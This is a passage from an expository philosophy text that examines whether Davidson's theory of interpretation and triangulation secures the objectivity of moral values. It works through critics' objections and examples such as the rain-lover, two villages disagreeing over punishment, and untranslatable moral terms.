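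Lillehammer explains why wanting something and judging it good are always closely connected on Davidson's theory. People want things because of features they take those things to have. Someone who wants a house because it is quiet could express her reason as the judgement that quietness is a good thing in a house. This explanation fits many human desires, but not the rain-lover's. Most people would also say that ice cream is better than pickled eels only in the sense that they like it more.

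Davidson also gives a more direct argument about value judgements. He thinks we learn words like "good" and "brave" in the same way as "nose" and "lavender", by noticing what other people apply them to. If a speaker's uses of such a word differ wildly from ours, we may decide she doesn't mean what we do by it. An interpreter who translates a word as "brave" will therefore find that she and the speaker agree that many acts are brave.

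This route starts with a speaker who already has value words, so it covers every agent only if every agent has value concepts. Davidson writes that creatures capable of thought and action do have concepts of evaluative properties and use them in their judgements. He counts this among several "thunderously obvious facts" and gives no further argument that such creatures need these concepts. The rain-lover seems to do without them, and nothing about the nature of interpretation rules her out.

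*Donald Davidson and Moral Realism* (Register 2006) offers a different account of how moral judgements and motives are connected. It links judgements that use thick concepts, such as "cruel", to desires, and those that use thin concepts, such as "wrong", to intentions. That may help to explain why people who think an act wrong tend not to do it. But the account too describes agents who already make moral judgements.

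### From agreement to truth

Even if the interpreter and the speaker make many of the same value judgements, most of these judgements may be false, or value judgements may not be the kind of thing that can be true.

Davidson uses logic to argue against the view that moral judgements cannot be true. Someone might say, "I ought to visit my sick friend and I will." A sentence that joins two others with "and" is true if and only if both are true. If "I ought to visit my sick friend" cannot be true, "and" must mean something different here, and Davidson doesn't think anyone has explained what. Simon Blackburn proposed that to call a moral judgement true is to endorse it. Davidson agrees that people use "true" in this way, but denies that this use explains what the word means or how it works in valid arguments.

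This shows at most that value judgements can be true or false. John Mackie accepted that, but thought they are all false because they presuppose values "in the world" and there are none. Davidson finds it strange to ask where values are, since weights and shapes have no location either, although the things that have them do. He may be right that this is a bad question, but an interpreter and a speaker could still be wrong about the same things, whether or not values have a location.

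The worry about shared error first arose over Davidson's reply to scepticism, in which he claims that most of anyone's beliefs about her surroundings must be true. If a computer fed two brains in vats the same hallucination, each might interpret the other with apparent success and find that the other's beliefs about hands and sunshine matched its own, even though nearly all these beliefs were false.

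Davidson asked his readers to imagine an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what would make a speaker assent to each of her sentences. This interpreter uses the ordinary method, so he will find that the speaker mostly agrees with him. Since he is always right, she must be mostly right. Thorpe (2017) explains in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error* that critics answered that we could also imagine an interpreter whose beliefs are all false. He too would find that the speaker mostly agreed with him, so she would have to be mostly wrong. Only someone who had already ruled out massive error would have grounds for preferring the omniscient interpreter.

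Thorpe concedes that appealing to an omniscient interpreter does not answer this objection, but denies that Davidson needs that argument. An interpreter has to explain why the presence of a cat makes the speaker utter a certain sentence. She can't do this if she is wrong about when cats are present, just as someone with false beliefs about yesterday's events can't explain what happened, however good their story is. The two brains are therefore not interpreting each other correctly. On this reading, Davidson requires an interpreter to attribute mostly true beliefs. He also speaks of agreement, but only because an interpreter has to rely on her own view of what is true.

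Thorpe adds that a theory requiring only agreement would contradict itself. The omniscient interpreter would conclude that the speaker believes she has hands, and the interpreter who is always wrong would conclude that she does not believe this. If both had applied the method correctly, both conclusions would be true.

This is a convincing defence of the claim about cats and hands, if we accept interpretivism. Thorpe does not apply it to values, and it is hard to see how he could. Suppose the citizens of two slave-owning cities approve of the slave market. A visitor from one city can interpret the people of the other perfectly well. He knows exactly which events make them say "a fine sale", and he is never wrong about what causes them to say anything else. He is right that the sale caused their approval, but he may be wrong to think that it deserved approval. The belief that a cat is present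 is true if the cat is there, but approval of a sale isn't correct just because the sale took place.

Register also thinks that the omniscient-interpreter argument fails, and prefers Davidson's later argument that what a belief is about depends on its causes in the world. Register extends that argument to moral beliefs, so that the general case against scepticism covers them too. R. H. Myers pursues a related idea using triangulation. In its simplest form, though, this approach would make the citizens' word "fine" true of whatever regularly prompts them to use it, including slave sales. They would then be speaking the truth when they praised the market. An abolitionist who called it vile, in a language whose words had different causes, might not be contradicting them, although the argument was supposed to make moral disagreement genuine.

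An omniscient interpreter would not help with values either. If he knows only the non-evaluative facts, he may still approve of slavery. To suppose that he also knows what is really good is to assume that there are facts about what is really good, which Davidson's critics doubt.

Davidson argues that shared values let us make sense of a common standard of right and wrong. He says he is "certainly" not claiming that whatever we agree on is therefore true. Shared error is much harder to take seriously when it concerns the most basic values. We can easily imagine that everyone in a society is wrong about slavery, because this has happened, but not so easily that everyone has been wrong to think that agony is bad. Our confidence about agony, though, surely comes from knowing what it is like, not from anything about how people interpret each other.

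### From pain and food to punishment

The northern and southern villages agree about pain, food and consistency, so they should be a favourable case for Davidson. Suppose a man stole some nets years ago. He is now old and bedridden, he will never steal again, and nobody outside the room will ever learn what happens to him. People in both villages know all this. The northerners say justice requires punishing him, and the southerners say justice forbids it. According to the argument from criteria, either one village is ignorant of some non-evaluative fact or the two mean different things by "justice". Lillehammer finds three sources of indeterminacy that this argument leaves out.

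The criteria for applying a value concept can themselves be evaluative. In Lillehammer's example, whether it is right to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it will do him any good, and someone could know all the non-evaluative facts without knowing whether it will. The villagers may likewise agree that a just punishment must not be cruel, but they can't tell from the facts about the old man's health whether a month in a cell would be cruel. They may also agree that desert and mercy both count, but find more than one coherent way to balance them.

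Another source is new cases, which the existing criteria may not cover. Suppose the old man has lost all memory of the theft, and neither village has dealt with such a thief before. Each could reasonably extend its idea of desert, and they could reach opposite results. Davidson allows that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer, and thinks this is compatible with objectivity. But as Lillehammer observes, people argue constantly about abortion, income tax and the allocation of resources, which are not unusual questions.

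Finally, competent speakers often disagree about the criteria themselves. A northerner thinks justice requires that the guilty suffer, and a southerner does not. They may still be talking about the same thing, since both think it unjust to punish the innocent. Lillehammer argues that the problem would remain even if they had two different concepts and so were not really disagreeing. If the man stole the nets from a boat that the two villages own together, the villagers would still have to decide what to do with him, and so which concept to act on. That choice is partly a question of value, which informed and reasonable people could answer differently.

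Davidson could still suspect that the northerners are confused, and that if they thought harder they might discover their belief in retribution was only anger. But nothing about interpretation supports this guess, since a visitor can understand both villages with the beliefs they already have.

Lillehammer concludes that Davidson's argument secures convergence only on a limited range of comparatively basic values, most clearly formal ones such as consistency and fitting one's actions to one's aims. Even agreement about pain is less secure than it looks, because charity requires an agent to share many of our values but may not require any particular one. Even someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake might be intelligible if the rest of her attitudes were coherent and responsive to the world. Davidson himself writes that fairness, justice and social welfare play "no favored role"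 when we work out what other people want.

This weakens the comparison between values and facts, though it doesn't prove that there is no truth about what the villages should do with the old man. As Lillehammer notes, we naturally suppose that facts extend far beyond what people must agree on to understand each other. For example, there is a fact about how many fish were in the bay this morning, but nobody needs to know it to talk to the villagers. Davidson's argument gives us no reason to think that truths about value extend beyond what people must agree on in the same way. Engel, in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, also judges that the argument falls short of genuine moral realism.

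These objections apply less to Hurley's version, because she does not expect interpretation to settle how conflicts between values should be resolved. According to Lillehammer, she thinks that what we ought to do, all things considered, depends on which theory best displays the coherence of our values, and she does not claim to have found a single such theory. If a northern and a southern theory of punishment were equally coherent, the villages could not use her view to decide between them.

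Lewis was sceptical too. Smith (1989) describes Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) as analysing what it is for something to be a value quite generally. The analysis is in terms of what people are disposed to value, which leaves open whether everyone is disposed to value the same things. A Davidsonian account would remove this worry, because it implies that a creature whose values were too unlike ours would have no values at all. Lillehammer reports that Lewis considered such an account and called it "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

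The quoted passage states this conclusion without arguing for it. Although it may seem surprising, the conclusion is consistent with the philosopher's own Principle of Charity, which requires the interpreter and the agent to share values only approximately. The northern villagers could easily meet that requirement, whatever they did to the old man.

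## Can two people's responses to a shared world fix what their normative beliefs are about?

The citizens of the two slave-owning cities could interpret each other perfectly and agree about the market, but Davidson's appeal to charity did not show whether they were right. In later work, he argued that a thought can be about one thing and not another only if two people respond together to the same thing in the world. He believed this holds for thoughts about value too. If so, our most basic normative beliefs are about the features of the world that cause them, and most of those beliefs are true.

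Davidson called the idea triangulation, after the surveyor's method of finding an object's distance by sighting it from both ends of a baseline. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, traces the analogy to a 1982 essay in which Davidson imagines being bolted to the earth. He could tell that an object lay somewhere along a line leading away from him, but not how far along, and he thinks he couldn't even make sense of the question. A thinker with no companion is supposed to be in the same position regarding what her thoughts are about.

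### A table and two people

Suppose a woman who has lived alone all her life makes a certain noise whenever she comes across a table. The table causes the noise, but so do the light travelling from it to her eyes and the stimulation of her retinas. Earlier causes include the carpenter, the tree and the Big Bang. Nothing in her behaviour singles out one of these causes as what she is thinking about, if she is thinking at all.

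Suppose a man joins the woman and also reacts to tables. Brinck (2004), in *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation*, describes three similarities that Davidson relies on. The woman reacts in similar ways to different tables, the man does too, and he finds her reactions to tables similar to one another. Different light enters their eyes, but if we trace the causes of their reactions outwards, they meet at the table, so Davidson takes the table to be what both are thinking about.

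Two people's responses often have more than one common cause. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes two people watching television on a couch. The light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the signal in the cable box and a battle in another country may all be common causes of what they say. Davidson once suggested choosing the nearest common cause. Here that would be the light, but the viewers are probably discussing the battle.

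Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, separates this problem of distance from a problem of aspect. Two people responding to a table may be responding to its shape, its colour, or the fact that it is wooden or in the way. An interpreter can vary the circumstances to see which matters. If a speaker makes a noise in response to a steel table but not a wooden chair, the noise isn't about wood. But any set of tables shares endlessly many properties, and Verheggen doubts that causes alone could single out one of them. She thinks the speakers have to single it out themselves, by treating some things as the same and others as different.

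### The idea of being mistaken

To sort things in this way, the speakers must understand that two things can seem the same without being the same. Davidson calls this understanding the concept of objectivity. Triangulation is supposed to explain both how anyone comes to have this concept and what thoughts are about.

Verheggen gives the example of two people who have been picking blackberries from a certain bush and one day find a bush with no berries. One insists it is their usual bush, now bare, while the other says they took a wrong turn. They cannot both be right, and neither can settle the matter just by saying so, which gives each the idea that a person's view of the world may differ from how the world is. A lone picker might wonder about the bush too, but Verheggen argues that whatever she decided would count as right by her own standards.

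Ludwig thinks an earlier self can take the place of a second person. In his example, a walker sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside, approaches, and two minutes later finds a small withered tree. She knows that men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she has an obvious use for the idea that she was mistaken. Verheggen would say that the walker is still the only judge of her disagreement with herself. But as Ludwig points out, wrong decisions have consequences. A lone picker who relies on a bare bush will go hungry, whatever she has decided about it. She still has to work out what her hunger shows, but so would two hungry pickers.

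Verheggen combines two arguments that most commentators take Davidson to offer separately, one about the objects of thought and one about the concept of objectivity. On her reading, a person can't settle which aspect of a thing she is thinking about without the concept of objectivity, and she can't have that concept without having talked with someone else about a shared world. Two lions stalking a gazelle triangulate only primitively. They respond to the gazelle and to each other, but this gives neither the concept of a gazelle. Her reading also implies that thought requires language.

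### Does the second person help?

Ludwig tests this with a story about a desert island. By a fluke, sand, seawater and coconuts form an exact physical duplicate of you. This creature, Robin, has never met anyone. She looks for food, builds a shelter, and arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". If you landed there, she would greet you in what sounded like English. On another island, a duplicate of your best friend, Friday, appears at the same time as a duplicate of you, and they soon start arguing about a blackberry bush.

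Verheggen must say that Robin alone has no thoughts, while Robin and Friday together do. Ludwig asks what could make the difference. Perhaps Robin's solitary behaviour fits some bizarre interpretation as well as it fits the natural one. But then Friday's behaviour before they meet will fit a matching bizarre interpretation, and the two interpretations should still mesh when Robin and Friday start talking. Their behaviour together would then leave the content of their thoughts just as open. If Robin's solitary behaviour is instead enough to fix that content, Robin can have thoughts without Friday.

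Verheggen replies that Ludwig has misunderstood the project. He compares patterns of behaviour as an outside observer would, whereas she thinks the participants help to settle what their words are about and that we can describe this only from within. On her view, even we could not interpret Robin and Friday without joining their conversation. She grants thoughts to the solitary creature only for the sake of argument, to show that it could never acquire the concept of objectivity and so could not have had thoughts after all.

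This reply makes her position consistent, but it doesn't explain how the conversation gets its content. If Robin and Friday are already disagreeing about a bush, they already have thoughts about it. Brinck argues that triangulation can't give anyone a thought with a definite content if it is only two bodies reacting to causes, but that if it already involves full thoughts, appealing to it assumes what it was supposed to explain. Brinck's solution is joint attention, as when a baby and its mother look at the same toy and each notices where the other is looking. This is more than a causal reaction, but it need not involve beliefs that either could put into words.

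Ludwig also questions the argument's underlying assumption that something else must determine what a thought is about. Perhaps being about something is a basic feature of minds with no further explanation. Verheggen answers that philosophers should not give up on an explanation too soon. This is reasonable advice, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Ludwig allows that if Robin does have thoughts, Davidson could keep most of his view by saying that a thinker must be *able* to communicate, even if she never has.

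### An act of cruelty

Suppose two people see a father beating his child, and both cry out in protest. The causal chains leading to their protests meet at the beating, so it isn't very hard to tell that they are responding to the beating rather than to something earlier or later in those chains. It is much harder to tell which aspect of the beating they are responding to. It may be the movement of the man's arm, the child's pain, the man's indifference to that pain, or the cruelty or wrongness of what he is doing.

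In "The Objectivity of Values", Davidson says that judgements about ordinary properties are true or false because the same properties tend to cause the same beliefs in different observers, and that moral values work in the same way. He writes of the "attitude-causing properties" of things and events. This account is fairly plausible for a thick concept such as cruelty, but it is much less clear what the property would be for a thin one such as wrongness.

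Ludwig thinks the witnesses need not be responding to wrongness at all. His example is sticking pins in people. We notice the pinpricks and the harm, and we judge the act wrong because we accept a principle against causing gratuitous harm. If that is how moral judgement works, two people can triangulate on the harm and still hold different principles about it. An interpreter could recognise someone's concept of wrongness from how it guides their actions, even if she applies the concept to different acts.

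Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, the source of the father example, describes the experience differently. On this account, witnesses see an immoral act straight away, rather than observing a neutral event and then adding a verdict, because their parents and teachers brought them up to see it that way. Adults praise a child who condemns the beating and correct one who says that the victim deserved it. This seems true to life, but it doesn't tell us what causes the reaction. A referee may see at once that a tackle is a foul because she was trained in the rules, although only legs and a ball are visible to her.

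Desires fit the pattern even less well than moral judgements do. An interpreter can match "Es regnet" to the rain that prompts it, but people often want food when there is none around. As Ludwig says, the function of a desire is roughly to get the world to match it, so what someone wants is not usually there to cause the desire.

### Properties that are both normative and causal

Robert Myers wrote the half of Myers and Verheggen's *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016) that deals with values. He avoids the problem about desires by applying triangulation to normative beliefs instead. He explains his reasons again in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley* (Myers 2020), part of a symposium on the book in the journal *Dialogue*, where he starts from a puzzle. Davidson says that people triangulate on values, but most readers think he held a view of desire that goes back to David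 Hume, on which a pro-attitude is little more than a disposition to act, and a normative belief little more than an expression of a pro-attitude. Such a belief would not be about any feature of the world, so people would have nothing to triangulate on.

Myers agrees that Davidson accepted the Humean idea that beliefs never move anyone to act without some pro-attitude, but he thinks Davidson rejected the Humean account of what pro-attitudes are. On Myers's alternative, normative beliefs do not depend on pro-attitudes. A person's pro-attitudes, as a system, aim to get normative matters right, so they tend to change when she changes her mind about what she has reason to do. Sultanescu (2020), in *Introduction*, notes that this leaves room for unruly desires, because the aim belongs to the system and not to each desire.

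Myers insists that triangulation can fix what normative beliefs are about only if there is a third point besides the two people, a property that causes their responses. Two neighbours bargaining over how late a party may go on also respond to each other and may well reach an agreement, but there is no independent fact about the right hour that they are trying to discover. Gilbert Harman thought that something like implicit bargaining fixes the content of many of our attitudes. Myers replies that this may be so, but that such bargaining isn't triangulation.

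So if people triangulate on the wrongness of the beating, wrongness must be one of the things that make them cry out. Davidson thought that physical properties determine all causal properties, and Myers concludes that they must determine normative properties too. This makes his view a kind of naturalism, but a non-reductive one, since he does not think we can define wrongness in physical terms. He calls it anomalous naturalism and models it on Davidson's anomalous monism, the view that every mental event is a physical event although no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He also wants his view to be non-revisionary, meaning that normative properties keep all the authority we ordinarily think they have.

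Myers thinks that if causal contact with normative properties gives our basic normative beliefs their content, we can presume that most of them are true, and he sees this as a large benefit. T. M. Scanlon thinks that there are normative truths that are not natural facts, and that we find them by adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. Myers objects that Scanlon has no theory of what gives normative beliefs their content, and so cannot explain why people who reason in this way should end up anywhere near the truth.

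Harman's well-known objection to views of this kind is that normative properties explain nothing. The child's pain and the witnesses' upbringing seem to fully explain the witnesses' protest, whether or not the beating was wrong. According to Sultanescu, Myers answers by extending anomalous monism. My belief that it is raining can explain why I fetch an umbrella, even though my body's movements also have a physical explanation. Likewise, the wrongness of the beating might explain the protest, even though the pain explains it too.

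If this reply works, it shows that wrongness could be a cause. Triangulation also requires the witnesses' word to be about wrongness and not some other property that comes with it. People react differently to a dentist and a torturer, so "wrong" isn't simply about pain. But it might be about pain inflicted without consent or without any good purpose, and an interpreter who described the common cause that way could account for the same reactions.

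The slave market is a harder case for Myers, since the citizens are right to praise it if the common cause of their reactions fixes what "fine" means. Myers could still say they are wrong if they learned the word from meals, weather and acts of kindness, because it would already have been about something good when they applied it to the sales. But someone would still have to decide which uses fixed the meaning and which were mistakes, and the citizens' reactions may be equally uniform in both kinds of use.

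### What a chess player wants

In the symposium, Ludwig also defends the Humean account of desire. Myers had described a woman who wants to beat credible opponents at chess because she thinks the skills this takes are worth developing. She could improve her chances by unnerving her opponents, but she is not at all disposed to do so. Myers concludes that her desire to win is sensitive to her beliefs about why winning is worth wanting, and is not a disposition to do whatever she thinks will help her win.

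Ludwig agrees that the simple disposition theory is false, but thinks no sophisticated Humean holds it. Desires have weights and compete with one another. The value of an action depends on how much the agent values each possible outcome and how likely she thinks that outcome is, as with the woman at the postbox.

Suppose the chess player values improving her skills at 10 and winning at 2. If she plays fairly, she thinks she has an 80% chance of improving and a 50% chance of winning, so fair play is worth 8 + 1 = 9 to her. If she unnerves her opponent, the chances are 10% and 90%, so that option is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. She will play fairly and won't intend to do anything else. On Ludwig's account, her belief that it is good to develop these skills just expresses her desire to develop them.

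Myers replies that this still gives her some reason to unnerve people, because it counts the 1.8 in favour of doing so, even though she may see no value in winning that way. Ludwig could set the value of winning at zero and count only the skills, but Myers says the same problem would come back. If a pill would give her the skills overnight, she might see no point in getting them that way. The Humean can say that she really wants to earn them, but Myers doubts that Humeans can keep making such adjustments forever.

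Once the Humean has described an agent's desire precisely enough, he may be able to say that she has it for no further reason. Myers's main objection is that this misdescribes her. Her desires seem to follow her judgements about reasons, and even the most sophisticated Humean has to explain that appearance away. Myers admits that he risks arguing in a circle if he rejects the Humean account only because triangulation requires him to. He replies that his overall view, including his naturalism and the account of morality he builds on it, is attractive enough to deserve consideration. That gives someone who already likes the overall view a reason to accept his account of desire, but it gives Ludwig very little reason to accept it.

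The rain-lover, who wants to get wet but does not think she has any reason to, is a useful test here. Ludwig's account fits her easily. Sultanescu describes Myers as holding that people are agents because they pursue the truth about both descriptive and normative matters. If that is Myers's view, he has to either deny that the rain-lover is an agent or attribute to her normative beliefs that she seems not to have.

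Paul Hurley (not the Susan Hurley who wrote *Natural Reasons*) would find such a belief in her desire itself. He agrees with Myers that Davidson rejected the Humean account, but he reads Davidson as following Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that nobody can intelligibly want a thing without seeing some good in it. On this reading, to want a tastier stew is partly to hold that a tastier stew would be desirable. Each desire thus aims at the good on its own, not just as part of a system. Ludwig and Hurley both rely on the same 1978 sentence, in which Davidson says that value judgements may express all pro-attitudes. Ludwig takes this to mean that the judgement merely voices the desire, and Hurley that the judgement is part of the desire.

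Myers answers Hurley with an example from Davidson's first paper on action. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing. If that yen is a pro-attitude, pro-attitudes can exist without a favourable judgement. Myers allows that the question remains open, but he thinks Hurley needs causal normative properties as much as he does. Hurley says judgements of desirability involve triangulation among the world, one's own desires and other people's. Myers replies that "the world" is too vague to be a third point, because the judgement must be about some particular property.

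Hurley also cites Davidson's warning that objectivism about values "should not be confused with realism". Myers takes the warning to be aimed at philosophers who treat values as objects and then wonder where they are. He thinks Davidson was a realist about normative properties, whatever he called himself. Ludwig would have to say that Davidson was confused when he extended triangulation to values, and Myers finds it hard to believe that Davidson made so large a mistake. But good philosophers sometimes accept conflicting claims, and the argument would be no stronger if Davidson had consistently believed it.

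### Is there room for ethics in the triangle?

Fergestad is sympathetic to triangulation but doubts that it can cover much of ethics. One of his reasons is that a person, unlike a table, can explain himself. Suppose the man in the street says the child was choking and he was trying to dislodge a piece of food. Then the witnesses were wrong about what they saw, even if their reactions matched perfectly. Fergestad concludes that people discussing someone's action must include that person in the conversation, and that what he says should count for more than what they say to each other. When a male lion kills a rival's cubs, human observers may all agree that it is dreadful, but Fergestad thinks it absurd to apply that judgement to the lion, whose form of life is so different from ours.

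Fergestad's other doubts are about moral words. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that words such as "justice" and "care" apply to a great variety of things with no single feature in common, so two people can hardly trace such a word back to one common cause. They can learn it only through long training, and he says that the causal chain then "loses all significance". This is probably too strong, because a child who learns "game" from chess, football and skipping is responding to real features of each, even if no feature is common to all three. But the lack of a common feature does count against Myers's hope that there is a single normative property at the apex of each triangle.

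Fergestad also discusses Cora Diamond's example of the dispute over slavery. Supporters and opponents looked at the same institution and both wanted to think well about justice, but their systems of moral ideas were so opposed that their responses did not converge. Fergestad concludes that triangulation is a good reminder that language depends on people's encounters with a world outside it, but that it is too general to account for the variety of moral language or for disagreements this deep.

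### Agents who share our surroundings but few of our reactions

Suppose some visitors make the same noise at a table standing in the sun, a warm stone and a sleeping cat, but not at a table in the shade. They group things differently from us, but we can feel warmth too, so we can soon work out what the noise is about. We don't need to share their habits if we can notice what they are responding to. If we could detect no pattern in their reactions, we couldn't find a common cause. Even then they might have thoughts, because Davidson's argument requires a thinker to have a partner to triangulate with, and that partner could be another visitor rather than one of us.

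Ludwig imagines sociopaths who share our surroundings but few of our moral reactions. They retire to an island and run a society on sociopathic principles. Their children are sociopaths too, and over the generations the islanders lose most of our moral vocabulary. He thinks visitors could interpret them without great difficulty, but would find that they shared no normative beliefs with us except those about prudence and evidence. The islanders could triangulate with the visitors on tables, boats and injuries, and could argue with one another about whether a plan was foolish. Myers could reply that beliefs about foolish plans are already normative, and that people must triangulate on them as well. That would save only a part of his view that has little to do with cruelty or justice.

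Imagine islanders who recoil when anyone spoils a symmetrical pattern. They punish offenders, shout a particular word at them, and argue about whether a given pattern was really spoiled. Their reactions have a common cause, and they understand that any of them may be mistaken. An interpreter could learn that asymmetry prompts the word. But she could not tell from the common cause alone whether the islanders believe that spoiling patterns is wrong, or only that it creates an asymmetry they hate. Myers would have a further difficulty. If spoiling a pattern is not wrong, wrongness can't cause their reactions, and he would need to find some other contact between the islanders and wrongness before he could say even that they have false beliefs about what is wrong.

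## Can we understand moral words that have no equivalent in our own language?

Anthropologists often say that they understand a people's morality and think most of it is false. This position looks quite ordinary, but it would be impossible if an interpreter could understand moral sentences only by finding most of them true, as Susan Hurley's use of Davidson seems to imply. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa, had no English word for what they call *mangu*, so he wrote a long definition instead. Koons (2001) reports in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* that the definition has two parts. Mangu is a substance in some people's bodies, which the Azande look for by autopsy in the dead and by consulting oracles about the living. It is also a psychic influence that they believe the substance gives off, which harms people's health and property. A reader can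 follow this definition, and even guess when a Zande will suspect a neighbour, without believing that anybody has such a substance.

*Thick description, fat syntax, and alternative conceptual systems* (1997) tries to reconcile anthropologists with philosophers who think we could not attribute beliefs to people radically different from ourselves. It proposes that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires works badly for such people, but that anthropologists describe their minds in another way, closer to some theories in cognitive psychology. This proposal would not help an anthropologist who thinks the Azande are wrong about witchcraft, since she has to attribute a belief to them before she can call it false.

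### Total and partial failures of translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) attacks the idea that two peoples might have concepts so different that neither could translate the other. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two peoples therefore have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. It fails totally if no significant range of sentences in one language has a translation in the other, and partially if only some ranges do.

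Davidson argues that we can make no sense of a total failure of translation. If we cannot translate any of the noises that some creatures make, we need another reason to call the noises a language. One possible reason is that they organise the world, or the creatures' experience of it. But nobody can organise a thing that has no parts. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and an instruction to organise the closet but not its contents would be bewildering. So a language that organises the world must pick out many of the things that ours does, and we could then translate some of it.

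Or perhaps the noises count as a language because they fit the evidence. Davidson thinks that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so the alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He doubts that we understand this combination, because Tarski's test for a theory of truth requires the theory to pair each sentence with a translation that states when the sentence is true.

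Someone might argue that a chain of translations could lead to a language we can't translate. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even if no English speaker could translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

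Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, points out that a language might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. He adds that Davidson does not need this part of the argument, because ruling out partial failure of translation also rules out total failure.

Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation relies on the trade-off between meaning and belief. If a companion with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a "handsome yawl", he probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch, though he may have mistaken the boat. Davidson thinks no evidence or general principle can force an interpreter to decide whether such a difference lies in someone's beliefs or his concepts. She can make either kind of difference clear only against a background of sentences she has already translated and mostly agrees with. Davidson concludes that we could never be in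 a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

People might have radically different concepts that we could never detect. As Goldberg notes, Davidson rules this out by assuming that a fully informed interpreter would miss nothing that a speaker means. Koons is not convinced. Damage to the left parietal lobe can leave people unable to tell left from right or do simple sums, which suggests that they have lost concepts the rest of us find basic. Koons thinks the whole human race might lack concepts that are just as basic to another species. We would never notice, but that would not show that we had every concept. A Davidsonian could answer that a fully informed interpreter need not be human, but then the argument no longer shows that *we* could translate every language.

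### A language full of unfamiliar moral words

Gopal Sreenivasan's "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001) concerns partial failure of translation. He invents a language, Q, with many thick terms that have no equivalent in ours. Koons quotes his account of one of them, "plonk". The tribe that speaks Q is fiercely proud and believes itself inherently superior. Its members express their pride partly by calling things plonk, and are also proud that some things are plonk. Part of the word's meaning is that if a man is plonk, his interests count for no more than an animal's.

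Suppose the tribe say of a captured stranger, "He is plonk." An outsider who does not think the tribe superior to anyone tries to interpret this by finding a sentence of her own that she holds true whenever they hold theirs true. "He is a captured stranger" might do, but it leaves out how little they think his interests count. She can add that his interests count for no more than an animal's, but she believes the resulting sentence is false. So she cannot both agree with the tribe and capture what they mean. The same problem arises with many other words of Q, so she cannot treat "plonk" as an exception.

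Sreenivasan argues that Davidson cannot dismiss these sentences as meaningless. The outsider can state in her own language what would make "He is plonk" true, while thinking that it is true of no one. Since Davidson explains meaning by truth conditions, he has no grounds for denying that she understands the sentence. She may have learned the word by what Sreenivasan calls going native. She lives with the tribe, notices what they are proud of, and picks up "plonk" from within Q, much as English speakers learn the German "gemütlich" without an exact English equivalent. Afterwards she can borrow the word into English or write a long definition, as Evans-Pritchard did.

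Koons concludes that Davidson was wrong to assume that we cannot understand what we cannot translate. But a borrowed word or a long definition is itself a kind of translation, as Koons admits. The example more directly challenges a different premise, that a correct interpretation must match most of the *moral* sentences people hold true with sentences the interpreter also holds true. That premise is false if the outsider understands Q.

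Davidson probably does not need it, since charity requires only overall agreement and allows for errors that an interpreter can explain. He even allows that a language may have simple predicates that no predicates in another language match, and thinks we can make sense of such gaps if they are local enough. The outsider agrees with the tribe about who is a stranger, which creatures are animals and what hurts them, and the tribe's pride explains why its members think so little of strangers. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, accepts that we can understand other people's values without adopting them, but he too thinks Sreenivasan is too hard on Davidson and Susan Hurley. He denies that they must find, for every thick concept, a purely descriptive one that applies to exactly the same things.

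This is a good defence of Davidson, but it leaves very little of the argument that moral outlooks must largely agree. If agreement about strangers, animals and injuries is enough, an outsider may think nearly everything distinctive in the tribe's morality is false. She still needs some normative concepts. She could not explain "plonk" without the idea that someone's interests can count for more or less, and someone without that idea could not learn the word from her definition. But she can share the idea with the tribe and still disagree with them about whose interests count.

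### Predicting the next case

We may learn from a definition what a word implies without learning when people will use it. John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider cannot predict how people will apply a thick term unless she tries to make sense of what they care about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* presents his argument as an attack on philosophers who split a thick term's meaning into a description, which settles what the term applies to, and an attitude for or against those things. If they were right, an outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases without knowing why its users care. McDowell thinks she could not, so he rejects the split.

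The encyclopedia's example is "chaste". Suppose a visitor from a society with no sexual rules spends a year in a village and lists the people the villagers call unchaste. They include a wife who slept with a neighbour, a widow who let a ferryman hold her hand, and a girl who danced with a soldier. The visitor concludes that a woman is unchaste if she touches a man outside her family. Then a nurse washes a paralysed man, and a wife exchanges passionate letters with a sailor she has never met. By the visitor's rule, the nurse is unchaste and the letter-writer is not, but the villagers think the reverse.

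She can amend her rule to exempt nurses and include letters, but McDowell's argument implies that later cases may keep proving it wrong. He accepts that an unchaste act must differ in some describable way from one that is not unchaste. But the unchaste acts may have nothing in common that anyone could recognise without using the concept. Philosophers call this feature of a concept shapelessness. If unchastity has it, no list of past examples would teach her how to judge new cases.

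Bernard Williams accepted McDowell's argument and thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of the word. A visitor would have to imagine what it is like to care, as the villagers do, that a wife should desire only her husband. She would then see why the letters matter and the washing does not, and could judge new cases as the villagers do. She could do all this without thinking that anybody ought to care about such things.

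Once she has seen the point, though, she may be able to write it down as a better rule. She might write that a woman is unchaste if she shows desire for a man who is not her husband, and a colleague could then apply this rule without imagining anything. Perhaps this rule would fail too, because the villagers also call a widow unchaste if she sells herself to men she despises. But in the passage Koons quotes, McDowell claims only that there *may* be no descriptive way to group the right cases. This challenges the assumption that a descriptive rule always exists, but it does not show that "unchaste" lacks one.

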